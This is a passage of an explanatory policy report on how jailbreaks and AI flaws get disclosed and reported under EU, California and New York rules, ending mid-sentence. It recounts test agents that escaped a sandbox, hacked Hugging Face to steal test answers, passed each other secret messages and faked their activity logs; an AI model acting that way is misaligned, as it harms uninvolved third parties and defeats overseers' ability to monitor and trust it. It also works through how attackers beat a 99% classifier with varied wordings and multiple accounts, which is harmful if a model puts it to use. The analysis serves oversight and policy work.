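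Non-disclosure agreements can keep a flaw private even after it is fixed. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent. The agreement for OpenAI's equivalent programme covers all prompts and findings. Participants in Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 don't sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

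Researchers have the opposite bias. They have reason to overrate a finding's severity because serious findings bring them credit and sometimes a bounty, and some publish to force a fix. They are better at judging whether a flaw exists than whether anyone has exploited it, since they usually can't see whether attackers have used the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest too. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, so he has seen first-hand how developers respond to findings, but he also has a professional interest in how they treat outside testers.

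A company might gain customers if a rival had to withdraw its model, so it has reason to exaggerate the rival's flaws. It has much less reason when the same technique works on its own model, and both companies might then prefer to share the details privately and say nothing to the public.

Officials have an incentive to declare a flaw actively exploited too readily, because they probably face more blame for an attack they failed to prevent than for a week-long chatbot outage. But an intelligence service that learns of a flaw early may prefer to exploit it quietly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes China's rules, which require companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days and bar people from sharing the details with overseas organisations other than the product's maker. A government with such early access has useful information,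 but it isn't a neutral judge of when to warn everyone else.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation accept jailbreak reports year-round and grade them against a common rubric. It would notify affected developers and governments at the same time, give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw, and then help the researcher publish. It would also pay bounties funded by the developers and publish statistics.

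This would address several of the incentives. A developer couldn't ignore a report that its competitors and the government had also received, and it couldn't quietly lower its severity rating. Funding from developers creates some risk that the organisation would go easy on them, though published statistics would make leniency easier to notice.

The proposal is weaker on exploitation because most reports would come from outsiders. The clearinghouse would still need developers to search their logs and report the results. It could ask for the ladder level, the date of first hostile use and the number of accounts involved, without asking for customers' conversations.

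Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert for as long as developers grade reports themselves. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and each such decision would appear in published statistics. This interim measure could work for decisions about exploitation, but the expert would need to see the relevant logs in confidence.

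The Shared AI Findings Exchange, a proposal the Linux Foundation published for comment in August, would instead collect evidence from organisations that use AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses to an industry alliance, which would look for recurring failures and notify those affected. This could help trace harm, as the hotel chain did in the example, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would mostly receive reports of the jailbreak itself.

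### FLARE-AI and the route to CERT/CC

Part of what a clearinghouse would need already exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and presents a tool that can send one report to many organisations. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two, run by CERT/CC and Google, included a question on whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. Developers need that information to tell a demonstrated flaw from a circulating one.

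FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields, downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

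The form's opening questions would not separate a criminal's successful bypass from a researcher's demonstration if neither had caused known harm, because someone could misuse the flaw in both cases. A question about whether anyone hostile has already used the flaw, and when, would fit later in the form, with the further questions about malicious use.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC, which is part of the university, review the reports it receives and, if they think it is warranted, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. CERT/CC has done this for ordinary software since 1988, which gives it an advantage over a new organisation. But FLARE-AI is voluntary, and its creators describe it as a tool for coordination, not for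 complying with reporting laws. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, it was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among its examples of such information. Late that year the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of how members used the agreement unclear. The Forum's *Progress Update* partly answered that criticism in February 2026 by confirming that members had shared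 vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but it gave no numbers.

The Forum seems well suited to early confidential warnings, which don't need much evidence because a false alarm does little harm. In the lighthouse example, the developer could have used it to warn other members on the first day. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members, though the Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier AI companies.

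The Forum is much less suited to deciding when to tell the public. Its members have a common interest in avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders can't check what they share or withhold. It doesn't take part in mandatory reporting either, according to its workshop slides, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In the slides, the Forum warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This concern is reasonable, because a company may stop sharing if it fears starting a legal deadline. But if companies learn through a confidential exchange that criminals are using a jailbreak, they shouldn't be able to act as if they didn't know.

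The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, also argues against building new institutions. He told a US House subcommittee that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective, and that these channels should focus on information people can act on (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law. His argument about speed is strong for warnings between companies, but existing channels give the public no independent check on a developer's decision to keep quiet.

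### Leaving the call with developers

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they have the logs. Only the developer could have found the February conversation in the lighthouse example, and it could do so without showing private conversations to anyone else. It also knows which safeguard failed, and it can block a prompt or close an account within hours. An outside panel might need days to understand the records, and each additional person with access to a working jailbreak could leak it.

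These reasons support letting the developer make the first decision, but they don't rule out an independent check. The developer could record each flaw's level, the evidence and the date, and let an independent reviewer inspect a sample of cases, including some it decided not to declare. Reviewing only the declared cases would catch false alarms but overlook misses, the mistakes a developer has most reason to make.

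How much outside review a decision needs depends on its consequences. A developer should be able to send a confidential warning on its own judgement, since delay could do more harm than a false alarm. If the developer decides not to tell the public about a successful bypass, an outside reviewer should examine that decision soon afterwards, because the developer benefits from silence. A government that wants to force a recall should first show its evidence to an independent reviewer, or do so within days of ordering the recall if the danger is too urgent to wait.

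The argument for having developers apply the threshold mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody has central logs of their use. Researchers can still demonstrate a jailbreak of such a model, and victims may recover the malware or messages the model produced. A clearinghouse that received both kinds of report could probably judge better than the developer whether criminals were using the jailbreak.

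## Working out which reporting duty applies

A developer that has recorded a model flaw as exploited still has to find out whether it must tell a government. Under the CRA, exploitation itself triggers the duty to report if the model belongs to a product the law covers. Under the newer laws on AI incidents, the duty mostly depends on harm. Under the EU's AI Act, it depends on what damage the model contributed to, and under the American state laws it usually depends on whether the result was a catastrophe.

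Criminals can therefore exploit a flaw every day without the AI laws requiring the developer to report it. A model can also cause a reportable incident when nobody has exploited it.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55(1)(c), which is to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It attaches to the model, so it shouldn't matter whether customers use an app or a website, as it does under the CRA.

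The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and most relevant providers have signed.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due, counted from when the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
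| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it has to report a cyberattack, presumably because a warning can still help others defend themselves against an attack in progress.

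The Code requires less proof than the CRA. The CRA requires reliable evidence of exploitation, whereas a signatory to the Code must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. The hospital ransomware case is therefore much easier to classify under the Code, because the company only needs good reason to think that its model helped.

In a hypothetical version of the earlier example, a customer uses a jailbreak to get password-stealing malware and asks for help sending it to a hotel chain's staff. The developer finds the conversation on 11 March 2027 and records the flaw as exploited. If the CRA applies, its duty begins then. On 20 March the hotel chain sends the developer matching malware found on the chain's computers. The developer now knows that its model was involved in a breach, and if the breach is serious, the initial report is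 due by 25 March. A regulator could argue for 16 March instead, because someone who asks for help sending malware to a particular company has probably tried to send it.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company is doing or recommending. If the company doesn't know something yet, it notes that in the report. The company then files updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps its records for at least five years.

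The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs that produced the harmful output and any "failures or circumventions" of safeguards. So a jailbreak that would not be reportable by itself must appear in the report if it contributed to serious harm. Developers usually disclose less about a flaw in their published enforcement reports.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If the hotel chain's security software had deleted the malware on arrival, that would have been a near miss. The company has to report near misses only in a serious incident report, as part of a pattern connected to that incident.

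The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm network act legal doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. It would also have expected the template to include a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

The Code's reporting commitment doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. People outside the company can raise problems themselves through the AI Office's confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes these tools.

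The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask the provider to withdraw a model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical dialogue with providers a "first tool of choice", so a company that misses a deadline by a day is more likely to be questioned than fined.

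Article 73 of the AI Act sets another duty to report incidents, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) treats this duty separately from the one on model providers. The EU has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. That probably delays the Article 73 duty in practice too, but it doesn't affect the duty in Article 55.

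### What California counts as critical

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires "frontier developers" to report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone accesses, alters or steals the model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
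- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

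This leaves out many of the worst things criminals could do with a jailbreak. Suppose a gang jailbreaks a hosted model to write ransomware, directs the attack itself and causes $2 billion of damage. The damage is large enough, but the model didn't help with a weapon, and people oversaw the attack. A prosecutor would have to stretch the wording to argue that the model evaded its developer's control, since it was the gang that evaded the controls. The developer might therefore not have to report the attack to California, even though the gang exploited a flaw in the model.

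The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations leaves another gap, because a capable model trained with less computing falls below it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but doesn't require them to.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the severity scale Anthropic proposed for jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating on that scale if other widely available models could produce the same output. SB 53 also disregards risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't an AI model of the same general kind, so a developer can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by pointing out that a competitor's model gives it too.

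Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal, which the public can also use. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 doesn't require developers to say which safeguard failed.

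### The same trigger in New York, with a shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody owes a report under it yet. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the version legislators passed in 2025 and adopted California's definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk" almost word for word. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition of "critical safety incident", and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among that law's subjects.

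California and New York differ mainly in timing and penalties. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
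| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
| Public access to reports | None, but an anonymised summary every year from 2027 | None, but an anonymised summary every year from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

In both states, all frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for ignoring it.

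The starting point of New York's deadline could matter as much as its shorter length. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering" an incident, so a developer might not start counting toward the deadline until it finishes its investigation. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, even if it is still checking them.

### The break-in that California didn't count

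SB 53 had its first public test in July 2026, in an incident that Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the hacking test.

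The agents took tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. KQED reports that this happened days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

Nobody had exploited a flaw in OpenAI's models, because no attacker was directing them. But a company uninvolved in the test had suffered a real break-in, and most people would expect a law on AI incidents to cover that.

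Arnold and Llerena concluded that SB 53 arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm on a scale that the break-in didn't reach. The fourth covers deceptive models and has several conditions. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to elicit hacking, which isn't the same as deceiving the developer. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in had injured nobody and cost little.

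On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). Later that month the research organisation METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to show than when Snow spoke. A reasonable official could still decide either way on whether the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation.

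In the EU, the same break-in would probably fall into the Code's five-day category. That category includes cyberattacks, and the Code covers a model's whole life cycle, including the period before release.

Arnold and Llerena point out a more basic problem with California's approach, which is that someone has to investigate an incident to know whether it involved deception or raised the risk of a catastrophe, but the purpose of requiring reports is to provide information for such an investigation. A developer that doesn't look very hard may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

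### Whether anyone has filed a report

Outsiders are unlikely to find out whether developers have filed reports under these laws. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the EU's Code doesn't require publication. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

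California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, should show whether Cal OES has reviewed any incidents. If it has reviewed none, there may have been no critical safety incidents, or developers may not have recognised or reported them. The summary will be hard to interpret without some idea of how many incidents developers considered and rejected.

### Schemes that don't oblige anyone

No US federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary partnership on cybersecurity. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing for AI models. On 12 June, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. The government can therefore suddenly order an American developer to withdraw a model because of a flaw that the developer had no federal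 duty to report.

The executive order also created a clearinghouse led by the Treasury secretary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says it coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. That role suits a bug that an AI model finds in a bank's software better than a jailbreak of the model itself, though the clearinghouse might still be a useful place to send a warning about a jailbreak.

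Two later agreements are also voluntary. Reuters reported that six companies agreed under the White House accord of 29 September to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. An auditor could check how a company decides that a flaw has been exploited, if the company shares its logs. The Paris Call of 9 November includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign it.

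The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It doesn't require companies to report anything, but it could make reports to different governments easier to compare. The European Commission wants its monitoring under the AI Act to align with the framework wherever possible.

### Four cases under each law

The table covers a developer that is large enough for all the AI laws to apply and offers its model through an app that the CRA covers. The state column assumes that New York's law is in force. Other laws, such as those on personal data breaches, may require separate reports.

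| Case | CRA | EU AI Act, using the Code's deadlines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a working jailbreak, and there is no known misuse | **Nothing owed** | **Nothing owed** | **Nothing owed** |
| A criminal uses the jailbreak to write messages that cheat a pensioner out of €40,000 | Doubtful, because there may have been no security breach | Report within 15 days if this is serious harm to property, otherwise **nothing owed** | **Nothing owed** |
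| A group jailbreaks an agent on its own account and uses it to steal a company's data | Doubtful, but a report is probably due if the group instead hijacked the company's own agent | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious, or 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | **Nothing owed**, unless the agent acted without meaningful human oversight and the harm was catastrophic |
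| A thief copies the model's weights from the developer's servers | Depends on how the thief got in | Report within 5 days | **Nothing owed**, unless the theft leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe |

Under the EU's rules, whether the fraud must be reported depends on what "serious" means. The loss could be most of the pensioner's savings but still too small for a regulator looking for systemic risks. If the same jailbreak helped cheat a thousand people, a report would be much more clearly due, but the developer would first have to work out that the cases were connected. It could then cover them in one report if they occurred within the reporting period, because the Code allows this for similar incidents.

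Stealing a model's weights doesn't exploit a flaw in the model, since the thief copies it without getting it to do anything forbidden. If the thief got in through an ordinary software vulnerability, whether the CRA requires a report of it depends on whether the vulnerability is in one of the developer's own products. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists a separate CRA duty to report severe incidents that affect a product's security. That duty could apply even if the thief used an employee's password.

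SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report. An employee's job could therefore involve managing the risk of an event that the employer doesn't have to report.

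### Proposals to require earlier reports

An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE bill came closest to requiring developers to report the exploitation of a model flaw before anyone is hurt. It would have given large developers 72 hours to disclose a "safety incident", a term that covered the theft of weights, the "critical failure" of technical controls, the unauthorised use of a model, and a model acting without a user's request. No harm had to have occurred, but the event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

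If a terrorist had used a jailbreak to get expert instructions for a biological weapon, this draft would have required the developer to report it even if nobody had built the weapon yet. The pensioner's case still wouldn't have counted. A researcher's demonstration of the same bioweapons jailbreak might have counted, since it could show that a control had critically failed. The draft therefore covered a narrower range of harms than the CRA but didn't always require a malicious actor.

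OpenAI made a different proposal after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that "could" bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the duty would cover some events before they do harm. But the proposal is about what models do inside the developer's own systems and wouldn't obviously cover a customer who jailbreaks a released model.

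Other proposals are less specific. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* mentions a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would make developers of leading models disclose risks.

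### The case for reporting before harm, and the case against

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers only have to report mass deaths or huge losses, governments will learn little beyond what they'd learn from the news. They would base the duty on how much a government could learn about risk from an event, and would at least require reports of stolen weights and loss of control, even if no one has been injured. The state reports are also short, so requiring more of them would add little work for developers.

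Developers' incentives are another reason to base the reporting duty on exploitation rather than harm. A company that discovers criminals using a jailbreak suffers only part of the harm caused by its silence, and may never connect the jailbreak to a victim. If it doesn't, it has nothing to report under a law that applies only to known harm. Software makers already have to report exploitation without waiting to find out how much damage it did.

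The main argument against making every bypass reportable is the number of reports. In the invented example of a model with 10 million conversations a day, the developer's classifier caught 90 bypasses daily. That developer would have to file about 33,000 reports a year, and Cal OES could do little with them. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident.

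The number of reports falls sharply if the law counts flaws instead of conversations. A developer could report the first time a hostile actor bypasses a particular safeguard and add later cases to the same report. Developers would still have to report many minor flaws, so the law could limit the duty to safeguards against serious harms, such as help with weapons or breaking into networks.

A broader duty could also discourage developers from looking for exploitation, since a company that keeps no logs will have nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that require reports on risk assessments but don't require the assessments to be good, and they would set minimum standards. The equivalent for exploited flaws would be to require developers to keep logs for a minimum period and search them regularly. That would cost more than filing the report, and customers who don't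 want their conversations kept would object.

Reports could also leak, because a government office that collects descriptions of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target. To reduce this risk, the developer could leave out the prompt and report only the model, the safeguard, the dates and the type of misuse. Early reporting can also take staff away from fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer send a brief notice first and provide the details after dealing with the incident.

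It is less clear what the government would do with the information. Cal OES can't repair a classifier, and a state agency may not have the expertise to judge one. Arnold and Llerena accept that reports are worth little if they stay in an office with limited authority, and want states to share them with federal agencies that can act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives a further reason to collect reports. Governments may get stuck with bad rules if they regulate AI too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Reports give them better evidence for later decisions while committing them to very little.

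The case for closing the gap is strongest for stolen weights. Thefts should be rare, so reports wouldn't overwhelm anyone, and theft is easier to define than deception or loss of control. The developer also can't recall or monitor the stolen copy. If California requires a report only after the theft leads to an injury, the warning will come too late to prevent that injury.

Developers should probably also have to report, at least in confidence, when a hostile actor bypasses a safeguard against serious harm. Most of these cases don't need a deadline measured in hours. SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Legislators could add a list of exploited safeguards to that summary and keep the short deadlines for emergencies.

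A published jailbreak with no known misuse is a much weaker candidate for reporting. Neither the CRA nor CISA treats a demonstration as exploitation, and minor jailbreaks appear constantly. A confidential warning to other developers would reach the people who can act on it sooner than a report to a state office would.

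## Meeting a deadline when the flaw cannot be fully fixed

The CRA gives a manufacturer 72 hours to describe an actively exploited vulnerability, but its reporting rules set no deadline for fixing it. That works for ordinary software because the manufacturer can usually release a patch that ends the case. An AI developer may weaken a jailbreak several times without ever stopping it, so the developer has to decide what to tell the authorities after each fix and when to consider the case closed.

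### What starts each deadline

Article 14 of the European Union's CRA, as adopted, sets three deadlines. Once a manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available".

Companies send the reports through ENISA's platform to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the EU country where they make their cybersecurity decisions. The early warning mainly needs a title, a summary, and the names of the company, product and version, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. Details of the flaw and the exploit are not mandatory until 72 hours. A developer that has found one criminal's conversation can therefore send the warning before it knows which safeguard failed.

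Under the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026), a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. The final guidance keeps this test, according to the law firm Jones Day. A customer's complaint or a newspaper story doesn't start the deadline, but the company should assess it immediately.

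A slow assessment can therefore delay the deadline. For example, two developers might receive the same tip about a jailbreak on 1 March. One searches its logs overnight, discovers on 2 March that a customer is using the prompt for extortion, and must send the early warning by 3 March. The other gives the tip to a busy team, finds the same evidence on 22 March, and has until 23 March. The second developer has met the 24-hour deadline, although it has ignored the Commission's emphasis on acting promptly. Some delay is legitimate, since it can take time to work out whether a customer is a criminal or a security tester.

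A regulator might struggle to prove that a company had delayed. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform opened on 11 September without a field for the date the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The company has to prove that date from its own records, so it should note when each tip arrived, who examined it and what they found. Fines under the CRA can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

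Old jailbreaks can also become reportable. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer needn't report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. But if it knew only about the flaw and later learns that someone is exploiting it, it must report the exploitation. A jailbreak that a researcher reported in 2025 could therefore trigger the reporting deadline if the developer finds a criminal using it now.

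### If no complete fix comes

The 14 days for the final report don't begin until some measure is available. If no measure ever becomes available, the final report never falls due. The CSIRT can still ask for intermediate reports, and the Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more.

With a model flaw, the 14 days are more likely to begin too early. A mitigating measure is enough to start them, and ENISA (2026) mentions security updates, workarounds and user guidance in its glossary for the reporting form. A new classifier would probably qualify even if some attempts still got through, so the developer would have to file the final report while the flaw was still partly open. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes mitigating measures, as the law does, although ENISA's factsheet mentions only a corrective measure, which could suggest waiting for a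 complete repair.

Banning the criminal's account probably shouldn't count as mitigating the flaw, but it is still worth mentioning in the 72-hour notification, which has to describe any measures taken.

From 11 December 2027, the CRA will also require manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall any product they have reason to believe doesn't meet the security requirements. If available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, according to Orrick's summary of the guidance. For example, it might stop an email assistant from sending messages without a person's approval. The guidance allows for some remaining risk, so an imperfect classifier wouldn't by itself make a model unlawful.

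### Ways to repair a hosted model

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | Speed | What it covers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the accounts involved | Minutes | The people the developer has caught, until they open new accounts | May cut off the owner of a stolen API key |
| Change the model's standing instructions | Hours | The known trick and some rewordings | May change answers in unrelated conversations |
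| Add or retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | The technique and many variations | More false alarms |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Possibly the underlying tendency, across many wordings | May change other behaviour, so the developer has to test the model again |
| Restrict access | Hours to days | Everyone outside an approved group | Locks out legitimate users who can't prove who they are |
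| Withdraw the model | Hours | Everyone | Nobody can use the model |

A developer can combine these measures, for instance by banning the criminal and restricting access while it trains a classifier. Restricting access may be difficult, since Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone when it couldn't check its customers' nationality.

### What the Fable 5 repair achieved

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days during the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak report. In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

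Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of tests or wordings behind the 99%, or how often the technique worked before the new classifier. The classifier was a much larger improvement if the technique had worked in 90% of cases than if it had worked in 5%.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of Amazon's report, so someone who asks the system to "fix this code" might still get similar help. That fits Anthropic's view that the help was never dangerous, but it means the 99% figure measures how often the classifier stops Fable 5 from answering, not how often the user goes without an answer.

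Anthropic doesn't say how many more false alarms the new classifier causes. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even with the original safeguards, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Outsiders who want to check a repair may have the same difficulty.

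Reducing false alarms also takes time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting a biology classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier to allow more harmless requests. The company also had to check that the classifier still caught harmful ones. A developer that rushes out a strict classifier to meet a deadline may therefore inconvenience its customers for weeks.

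### Trying a 99% block a hundred times

If a classifier stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 independent tries and a 63% chance in 100.

But the tries may not be independent, because a classifier will often give the same text the same score every time. If 1% of wordings always get through and the rest never do, someone who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Someone who picks 100 different wordings at random has a 63% chance, and can reuse or sell any wording that works.

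Skilled attackers may do better than 63%, because they learn from each refusal instead of choosing at random. If the developer monitors use and bans an account after ten blocked attempts, a person with one account has only about a 10% chance of getting through, assuming the attempts are independent. With ten accounts, the same person can make 100 attempts, which raises the chance back to 63%.

If people make 10,000 attempts that resemble the developer's tests, about 100 will succeed on average, even if the attempts aren't independent and the successes all come from a few wordings. If the technique had worked 35% of the time before the repair, about 3,500 would have succeeded. Telling the authorities that the repair cut the expected number from 3,500 to 100 would be more useful than telling them only that it blocks 99% of attempts.

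### Whether these flaws can be closed at all

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a journal article by a NIST researcher, gives the most formal argument that these flaws can't be fully fixed. On 9 June, NIST promoted the result as a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

An earlier version, Vassilev (2025), sets out the proof. It treats a guardrail as a checker, C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. The checker returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify. Let Π be a policy that blocks certain prompts. Theorem 2 states that for any checker C_Π, there is a truth T_Π such that

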